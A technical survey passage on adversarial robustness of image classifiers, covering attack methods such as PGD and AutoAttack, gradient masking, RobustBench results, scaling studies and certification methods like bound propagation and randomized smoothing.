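For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. The preprint's main comparison instead uses about 20 for natural images, an estimate based on the distances between neighbouring samples. That method gives at least 500 dimensions for the network's set. The gap is larger for ImageNet, where an ordinary network's sets spread into more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, gave similar numbers, and a caption of random letters produced a set just as large as "a photo of a bedroom" did.

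Their explanation of adversarial examples is that a set filling so many dimensions must pass close to every image. A toy model makes the idea concrete. Put a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions at a random place in an n-dimensional cube and pick another random point. The expected squared distance between them is approximately

$$\frac{n-d}{6}+\max\!\left(0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R\right)^{2}$$

where R is here the ellipsoid's average radius (the root mean square of its axes). The first term arises because two random points differ by 1/6, on average, in the square of each coordinate, and the ellipsoid cannot make up the difference in the n − d directions that it lacks. In simulations with n = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a thin ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions.

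In the toy model, sets of higher dimension are nearer, but not near enough to produce an imperceptible perturbation. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is fourteen times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks listed on RobustBench, with robust accuracies from zero to above 70%. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, down to a participation ratio of about 250 for the most robust networks. The sets with the lowest dimension were also the furthest from random starting points. In a few cases the samples were recognisable, such as those for "horse", "dog" and "deer" from one network with 71% robust accuracy, while samples from ordinary networks looked like static. A smaller group of ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

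The sampling method makes it hard to read this as cause and effect. Every sample begins as random noise, which spreads evenly in all 3,072 directions. A tiny adjustment is enough to make a fragile network 90% confident, so the samples stay almost identical to the original noise, and their participation ratio must be near the maximum. Making a robust network that confident takes large adjustments, which leave common traces in the samples and lower the ratio. High dimension could therefore be another symptom of fragility, measured by a procedure that closely resembles an attack.

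Strictly speaking, the set of inputs with more than 90% confidence has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, including the most robust. A network's confidence varies continuously, so if an input passes the threshold, all inputs close enough to it pass too. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, and can't by itself establish how much of image space the set occupies.

The correlation across 18 networks would have counted against the hypothesis if robust networks had accepted sets just as spread out as ordinary networks do. It cannot show that lowering the dimension produces robustness, because adversarial training, the dominant method among RobustBench entries, may change both at once. Salvatore and colleagues note that none of the networks was trained to target the dimension itself, and suggest that new methods could do so. Reducing the dimension without adversarial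 training and then measuring robust accuracy would test the causal claim.

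## Attack experiments: searching for the smallest change that causes an error

Testers measure a model's robust accuracy by attacking it. For each test image, an algorithm searches the perturbations within the budget for one that makes the model err. If it finds one, the image counts as a failure, and otherwise as a success.

### The first searches

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated the search as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they wanted the shortest perturbation δ, in the ℓ2 norm, that makes the network answer l and keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. An exact solution is out of reach for a deep network, so they used a standard optimiser to minimise a combined quantity:

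$$c\,\lVert\delta\rVert + L(x+\delta,\,l)$$

The loss L is low when the network is confident in the wrong label l. The constant c sets how much the length of the perturbation δ matters relative to the loss. The researchers adjusted c to find a short δ that still produced l.

The researchers' search found a change that caused an error for every image they tried, on every network. For the ImageNet network AlexNet, the typical change to a pixel value was 0.0065, less than two brightness steps out of 255. On MNIST, typical changes of 0.065 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise of scale 1, about fifteen times as large, left 51% of the digits correctly classified, although people could hardly read the noisy digits.

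Many of the altered images also fooled other networks. One network misclassified 20.3% of the digits altered to fool a larger one, but made no errors on digits with Gaussian noise of scale 0.1. An attacker without access to a model can therefore build a substitute, alter images to fool it, and try those images on the original model.

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced this slow search with a single step. They used the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list of slopes that gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list. Their fast gradient sign method then changes every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

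$$\delta=\varepsilon\;\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

For a linear classifier with two labels, this is the aligned change from the worked example, and no other perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit moves the score further toward the wrong label. For a deep network, it only approximates the worst perturbation, but it still made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of digits at ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. Goodfellow and colleagues took this result as support for their linear account.

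The approximation has limits because of the non-linearity that *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* measured. The slopes calculated at the original image are no longer fully accurate by the end of the step, so an attack can do better by taking short steps and recalculating the slopes after each one.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues made this approach the standard test. Their version of projected gradient descent (PGD) works as follows:

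1. Choose a random perturbation δ⁰ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image x + δᵗ.
3. Change every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any value that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

As a formula, with Π for the projection, one round is

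$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta^{t}+\alpha\;\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{t},\,y)\big)\Big)$$

For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each value of δ to the range [−ε, +ε]. For an ℓ2 budget, it shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer. Implementations also keep the perturbed image's pixels between 0 and 1.

With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, a pixel might start with a random change of +3/255. If its slope stays positive, the change grows to 5/255, 7/255 and then 9/255, which the projection cuts to 8/255. If the slope later turns negative because other pixels have changed, the change falls back to 6/255, a correction the one-step method can't make.

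The random start matters because the loss has many local peaks within the budget, and a climb from one starting point may end on a low one. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The peaks they found were far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions, but all had similar heights. The researchers conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD does, but accepted that there might be isolated higher peaks that such attacks can't find.

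### Why a surviving image proves little

A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, since anyone can run the model on the altered image and check the answer. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a failed search may have missed a change that causes an error.

This bound can be very loose. Mądry and colleagues measured one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with several attacks at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean inputs to 56.1% under the one-step gradient-sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. A tester who had stopped at one step would have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten points. Restarts also lowered the measured accuracy of their MNIST network at ε = 0.3, from 93.2% with 40 steps of PGD from one random start to 90.4% with the same attack from 20 starts.

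Testers can tighten the bound by combining attacks image by image. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 40 out of 100, and another breaks images 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but only 30 images survive both, so the bound is 30%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend reporting this combined figure instead of the best single attack's result. They also argue that testers shouldn't artificially limit the attacker's computing time, because a model that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

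### Gradient masking

PGD follows gradients, so it can miss errors when a defence makes the gradients uninformative, a problem called gradient masking. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few levels before passing the image to the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel then usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Some image within the budget may still round to one that the classifier mislabels.

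Athalye and colleagues investigated how common masked gradients were among defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They examined the nine papers that claimed robustness to a fully informed attacker, leaving out two that offered mathematical proofs and one that considered only attackers without access to the model. Each attack kept to the norm and budget chosen in the paper, so a successful attack contradicted the paper's claim. Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly.

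Athalye and colleagues sorted the defences by how each one spoils the gradient. Some defences use a step that has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of 1s and 0s, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's answer but a smooth approximation to compute the gradient, which they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, but following them for many steps still leads to inputs that the network misclassifies. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of about 8/255, the designers' own attack had left 50% accuracy, and the new attack left 0%. When the designers combined the encoding with adversarial training, they measured 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, which is worse than the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for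 Mądry's network without the encoding.

Other defences add randomness. Xie and colleagues resized each image by a random amount and padded it at random before classifying it, so a perturbation that worked for one draw often failed for the next. The remedy is to attack the average over random transformations t, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

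Here f stands for the classifier's scores, not its final label. At every step, the attacker estimates the right-hand side from a sample of transformations. The defense's designers had measured 32.8% accuracy and dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". The averaged attack reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted the attack on an image as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten trials.

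A third group of defences runs a long internal computation, such as repeatedly adjusting the image to look more natural before classifying it. Gradients tend to shrink to nothing or grow without limit as they pass back through so many stages. A smooth approximation again solved this problem for one such defence, PixelDefend, and reduced its accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN, the defence they broke only partly, also belongs to this group, and their attack on it succeeded for 45% of MNIST digits.

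The two defences that did not rely on masking, including Mądry's, both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either paper's claimed accuracy. The nine papers show that specialists, including reviewers, could accept figures that were wrong by tens of percentage points, because the designers had usually tested with attacks that their defence had disabled. Since all nine came from one conference, they can't establish how often defences fail in general.

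Masking can often be detected because it disables strong attacks more than weak ones. An attack with many steps should do at least as much damage as a one-step attack, and an attack with full access to the model should do at least as much as one without it. Thermometer encoding failed the second check before anyone had designed a special attack against it. Perturbations transferred from another model reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' full-access attack reduced it only to 80%. Accuracy should also fall as the budget grows, and reach zero when the budget is unlimited. Mądry and colleagues applied this reasoning to a paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that reported 70% accuracy under the gradient-sign method with ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly 70% of the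 time.

Masking can also arise during training without anyone designing it. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked a CIFAR-10 network as it trained against a one-step attack, which requires less computation than training against PGD. Within 100 batches of training images, the network's accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. After the collapse, its accuracy under a three-step attack climbed to 86%, so a tester who used only that attack would have concluded that the network was becoming more robust.

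### AutoAttack, and attacks built for one defence

Designers who choose their own attack can pick a weak one, even in good faith, by setting a poor step size or stopping too early. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, removes most of these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if none of them makes the model misclassify it.

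The first is a form of PGD that begins with long steps. When the loss stops improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. It maximises the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label.

The second uses the same procedure with a different loss, because cross-entropy has a weakness. If a designer multiplies all of a network's scores by 1,000, every answer stays the same, but the network becomes so confident that the slope of the cross-entropy vanishes within computer precision. Croce and Hein therefore devised a loss based on a ratio of score differences. Its basic form is

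$$-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where z_y is the score of the right label and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged. The standard version of AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one particular wrong label after another.

The third part is the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error instead of the highest loss within a fixed size limit. It repeatedly approximates the decision boundary as flat, moves to that flat boundary, and pulls the result back towards the original image. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), random restarts improve the results. Each restart begins at a random point whose distance from the original image is half the size of the smallest successful perturbation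 found so far.

The last part, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masked gradients have no effect on it, but its search is usually less efficient than a gradient-based one. It changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps a change only if the model's scores move towards an error.

This fixed set of attacks makes results comparable across hundreds of models. RobustBench, the leaderboard that relies on it, generally excludes models that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop on each input. These exclusions correspond closely to the three ways of spoiling a gradient that Athalye and colleagues described.

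No fixed set of attacks can anticipate every defence, however. Athalye and colleagues therefore also call for adaptive attacks, which an attacker builds with full knowledge of how the defence works, after its designers have specified it completely. If the designers then change the defence, the attacker has to start again. The result of an adaptive attack depends on the attacker's skill and effort, so defences that faced different attacks are hard to compare. Evaluators can use the fixed set to compare defences, and an adaptive attack to check whether the fixed set gave a reliable result for a particular defence.

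Testing a defence against only one attack can make it look stronger than it is. In *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), a test of video classifiers, rotating the video before classification raised average accuracy under one attack from 9.2% to 58.0%, but under an iterated gradient-sign attack only from 5.2% to 14.0%.

### Where the scores stand

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings in July 2026. For each ranking, the table gives the leading model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the average across all entries. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but are divided into 100 classes.

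| Test | Models | Leader, clean | Leader, under AutoAttack | Average, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 46.69% |

MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues published in 2024, leads all four rankings. The method starts with a network that is already robust and replaces any internal feature value close to that feature's average with the average itself. On CIFAR-10, the leading model's clean accuracy is about six points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary models.

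The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies about three quarters of test images under changes of at most eight brightness steps. Mądry's network scored 45.8% in 2017, and undefended networks usually score close to zero.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) provides a second ImageNet measurement, testing four adversarially trained networks on 1,000 images at 4/255. The best, a Swin-L network, scored 79.7% on clean images, 63.9% under 100 steps of PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack. With only 1,000 images, the AutoAttack figure has a margin of error of about three points, so its lead over the 62.12% in the table is too small to be meaningful. All four networks scored lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, and the gap was widest for the weakest network, which scored 46.5% under PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack.

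The rankings have hardly changed. According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reported a higher figure for CIFAR-10, with 76.4% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 91.9% clean accuracy. Wang changed only the last stage of a strong existing network. The new stage compares an image's internal features with an average for each class and chooses the class whose average is nearest. Part of each average comes from the other images in the same test batch, which the original classifier first sorts into classes.

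Wang acknowledges that this sorting masks gradients because it changes abruptly, and therefore designed an adaptive test. It attacks the original classifier and a smoothed version of the new one, then runs the resulting images through the new model itself. The test also includes Square Attack. The original network scored 74.1% under this test, so the gain is 2.3 points.

The comparison may favour the new model. The original network is one of the two stand-ins, so it is attacked directly, whereas the new model is mostly tested with perturbations computed for a slightly different model. Perturbations weaken when transferred in this way. Seven steps of PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network to 50.0% when computed on the network itself, but only to 64.2% when computed on a separately trained copy. Wang's stand-ins are much closer to their target than that copy was, so the loss of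 strength should be smaller, but even a small loss could account for part of the 2.3-point gain. The new model's prediction for one image also depends on the other images in the batch, which the usual definition of robust accuracy does not cover. An independent attack designed for this model would be more informative than a more precise leaderboard score.

### Would larger models and more data be enough?

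CIFAR-10 is a small problem by modern standards, so progress may have been slow because nobody has used enough computing power. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by measuring how robustness grows with scale. They trained WideResNet networks in eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million artificial images from several image generators. All training used perturbations from a ten-step attack.

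To these results they fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. One of them is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants that the fit determines. (This α is an exponent, not PGD's step size.) The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on how closely the artificial images resemble real ones, since poor images are less useful however many there are. The fitted formula also predicted results accurately for two generators that they had left out of the fitting.

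According to the formulas, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had been trained on. A network with fewer than a third as many parameters, trained on more data with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, about one point higher. A larger training run reached 73.71%, a record at the time, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

Further gains from scale alone appear to require far more computation. For training images of perfect quality, the fitted curve levels off near 90% accuracy under attack. From a small experiment of their own, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that humans score about the same on the same perturbed images. They calculate that a model would need roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to reach that level, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. Their record model took a little over 10²¹ operations,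 nearly a billion times fewer.

The plateau is much less certain than the slow rise in scores. No network in the study scored above 74%, so the 90% figure depends on a constant in a formula extrapolated far beyond the data. The formula also describes only one family of networks, one dataset and one way of training. A better method would produce a different curve, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress requires more efficient training and better network designs.

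The small gains since then fit that conclusion. MeanSparse raised the CIFAR-10 record to 75.28% by altering a trained network of the same design and size as theirs. Wang also started from their network and reached 76.4%. Both results took far less extra computation than the formulas predict for the same improvement, but neither is evidence of a way to reach 90%.

### Other budgets, other norms and everyday use

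Robustness can end abruptly just outside the budget used in a test. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and found that its accuracy dropped sharply soon after that point. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports retraining the same design with budgets of up to 1.0, but training failed for every budget above 0.3. Failure was inevitable beyond 0.5, since the attacker can turn every digit grey. Between 0.3 and 0.5 the digits are still mostly distinguishable in principle, so failure there probably has more to do with the training method than the task.

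Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever find, although an attacker can reach them in a few dozen gradient steps. A model with a robust accuracy of 75% may therefore fail on far fewer than a quarter of the slightly altered images it receives in use.

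## Certificates: proving that no small change alters the answer

Even if an attack fails, a harmful perturbation may still exist. A certificate is a mathematical proof that, for a given image, the model gives the same answer under every perturbation within the budget. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the true value lies between the two. A certificate does not prove that the true label stays the same under those perturbations.

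### A bracket around the true value

In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) measured both bounds on the same networks. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, networks trained to be easy to certify averaged 81.59% clean accuracy, 70.62% accuracy under AutoAttack and 64.43% certified accuracy. Their average robust accuracy therefore lies between 64.43% and 70.62%. For the about 6% of images in this gap, AutoAttack found no error and the verifier found no proof of robustness within its 600-second limit per image. At 8/255 the range was narrower, from 35.05% to 36.40%.

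The range between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can also be too wide to be useful. An adversarially trained network of the same design scored 73.26% under AutoAttack at 2/255, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. Most of that gap probably comes from proofs the verifier could not finish, since AutoAttack is unlikely to have missed errors on seven in ten images. A low certified accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model is fragile.

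*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) divides certification methods into exact and conservative ones. Given enough time, an exact method either proves that no harmful perturbation exists or finds one. A conservative method either proves that none exists or returns no answer, which can happen even when the model is robust.

### Exact verification: each unit on or off

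Most verified networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a, a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant, and outputs max(0, a). The unit is "on" if a is positive and "off" otherwise. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function of its input, and standard solvers can quickly determine whether any wrong label can outscore the right one within an ℓ∞ budget. The difficulty is that a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

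*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids trying most of these combinations. The solver treats the total entering each unit and the value leaving it as separate variables, and allows them to be temporarily inconsistent. It repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only for units where repair keeps failing.

They tested it on prototype networks for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs but only five inputs, such as the speed and course of a nearby aircraft. At one test point, the solver took 24 seconds to find a perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 that changed the network's advice, and 609 seconds to prove that none exists within 0.025. The smallest change that alters the advice at that point is therefore between 0.025 and 0.05, and more runs would narrow the range. At another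 point, the proof took 6 seconds for a budget of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1.

Each of these proofs covers only the inputs near one particular input. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove that a network is stable around every input at once. This requires two copies of the network side by side, and they succeeded only for small networks.

### Why no fast method works for every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input within given limits produces an output within given limits. It belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, because one can check a proposed input by running the network on it. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, but nobody has found one.

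To show that finding such an input can be hard, they translate a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. One ReLU is enough to evaluate a clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

$$y = 1-\max\big(0,\;1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)\big)$$

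The value of y is 0 if all three terms are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network computes "not c" as 1 − c and adds up the y values of all the clauses. With k clauses, the sum can reach k only if some choice of values satisfies the whole formula.

A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the construction has to exclude fractions. The expression printed in the paper for this purpose fails to exclude 0.5, but the theorem survives, because a different condition works:

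$$\max\big(0,\,x-\tfrac12\big)+\max\big(0,\,\tfrac12-x\big)=\tfrac12$$

The left-hand side is the distance between x and ½, so only 0 and 1 satisfy the condition.

NP-completeness describes how hard verification is in the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to verify. In the aircraft experiments, the depth of nested splits always stayed well below 300.

### Bound propagation

Conservative methods avoid the on-and-off cases by calculating limits on each layer's output. The simplest, interval bound propagation, keeps a lower and an upper limit on each unit's value.

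Take two input values, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. After any allowed perturbation, x₁ lies in [0.5, 0.7] and x₂ in [0.3, 0.5]. Let the network have one layer of two units,

$$h_1=\max(0,\,2x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$$

and let its margin, the score of the right label minus that of the wrong one, be m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.3. Without a perturbation, m is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the answer is right. The bounds follow in three steps:

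1. The total 2x₁ − x₂ is lowest when x₁ is at its lowest and x₂ at its highest, which gives 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. At the opposite extreme it is 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1. So h₁ lies in [0.5, 1.1].
2. In the same way, x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 0.4, and so does h₂.
3. The margin is at least 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.2.

The bound is negative, so the method cannot certify the answer, even though the answer is safe. Neither total can fall below zero, so the margin is exactly (2x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.3 = x₁ − 0.3, which is never below 0.2. The interval bound is too loose because it combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.5, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.7. With half the budget, h₁ lies in [0.65, 0.95] and h₂ in [0.10, 0.30]. The margin is then at least 0.05, so interval bounds certify the answer.

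Tighter methods pass formulas in x₁ and x₂ from layer to layer instead of numbers. In the example, x₂ cancels and the method finds the true minimum of 0.2. If a unit's total, a, could be either positive or negative, the method encloses max(0, a) between two straight lines, which loosens the bounds somewhat.

Current exact verifiers combine these bounds with case-splitting, in a scheme called branch and bound. They first calculate bounds for the whole budget. If these are inconclusive, they pick a unit that could be on or off and calculate tighter bounds for each case. They continue until every case has a proof, one case yields a real error, or time runs out.

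Designers can also train a network so that its bounds stay tight. In the most successful recent methods, the training loss mixes the loss on an attacked image with the worst loss that interval bounds allow. Interval bounds are the loosest in common use, but they work best in training. De Palma attributes this to their smoothness, which makes the loss easier to minimise.

Networks that are easier to certify tend to be less accurate on clean inputs. The adversarially trained network with almost no certificates had a clean accuracy of 88.23%, compared with 81.55% for the certifiable network that De Palma trained to imitate its internal features. Imitation still raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained the certifiable network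 to imitate the adversarially trained one's output probabilities instead. They report up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy than from imitating features in the same setup.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues took a different approach that never looks inside the network. They build a new classifier, the smoothed classifier, which returns whichever label an ordinary "base" network gives most often when Gaussian noise of scale σ is added to the image. To certify an image x:

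1. Train the base network on noisy images, so that it learns to label them.
2. Make 100 noisy copies of x, run the network on each, and take the most common label, A, as the candidate.
3. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the network returns A.
4. From this count, calculate a value p_A that the true probability of A exceeds with 99.9% confidence. Every other label then has a probability of at most p_B = 1 − p_A.
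5. If p_A is above one half, return A and the radius R. Otherwise, abstain.

The radius is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two inverse values are about 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below 1.16 changes the smoothed classifier's answer. On CIFAR-10, the noise itself has a typical length of about 28.

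The proof considers what an adversary gains by moving the image. Adding δ to x shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. All that is known about the base network is that it returns A on at least 99% of the original cloud. In the worst arrangement, the remaining 1% lies behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ, as far as possible in the direction of the shift. The probability of A after the shift is then

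$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

For a shift of length 1, the probability of A is Φ(2.33 − 2), or about 0.63, so A still wins the vote. The probability falls to one half at a length of 1.16. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other arrangement gives A a lower probability, and that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p_A and p_B alone.

With two labels, R is the same expression that earlier gave the distance to a flat boundary from the error rate in noise. That distance was an estimate that could be wrong for a curved boundary, but R is a guaranteed minimum for any base network. Accuracy under random noise, an average-case measurement, therefore gives a worst-case guarantee.

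The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base network, used without the noise and the vote, may still fail on a perturbation of length 0.1. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because it is based on a sample, so as many as ten wrong certificates among 10,000 certified images would not be surprising.

### What smoothing costs

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card, so they certified only 500 photographs. The full set of 50,000 validation images would have taken about two months. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An adversary can make the classifier abstain, even within the certified radius, by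 bringing the vote close to a tie.

Later methods try to reduce the computation required. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 certificates computed on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, using 10,000 copies of each image.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the 99.9% confidence limit for p_A is only 0.99993, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies. Using more noise also raises the limit, but it hides the object as well as the perturbation. On ImageNet, the best classifier for a radius of 0.5 used σ = 0.25 and had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy. The best classifier for a radius of 3.0 used σ = 1 and had 44% clean accuracy and 12% certified accuracy.

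Gaussian smoothing is weakest against ℓ∞ perturbations. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that it certifies only ℓ2 balls. Changing each of n values by ε gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√n, so an ℓ2 radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√n. At the usual ImageNet size, √n is 388, so the example's ℓ2 radius of 1.16 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about three quarters of one brightness step. Certifying the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, about twice the radius at which Cohen and colleagues could certify only 12% of images. They point out that larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise, which allows a larger σ and partly offsets this loss.

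### What recent methods certify

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports some of the highest recent ℓ2 figures from smoothing. Recent ℓ∞ figures come from networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained as test problems for the annual verification competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the competition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

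| Images | Norm and radius | Certified accuracy | Guarantee | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 66.04% | certain | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 35.49% | certain | Ladner and colleagues |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 14.12% | certain | De Palma |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.75 | 44.3% | statistical | *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness* |
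| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.5 | 32.7% | statistical | *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness* |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 2.0 | 24.8% | statistical | *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness* |

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 19% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, so the last row is an improvement of about six points in seven years.

Some methods do better than those in the table. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that its method beats all earlier ones on ImageNet except those that use diffusion models, which are image generators that work by removing noise. The diffusion methods take 9 to 12 times as long to run. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, De Palma notes that the best certified results come from Lipschitz networks, which are designed so that no score can change by more than the size of the perturbation.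 If the right label leads by more than 16/255, no perturbation of up to 8/255 can change the answer, and checking this takes a single run of the network.

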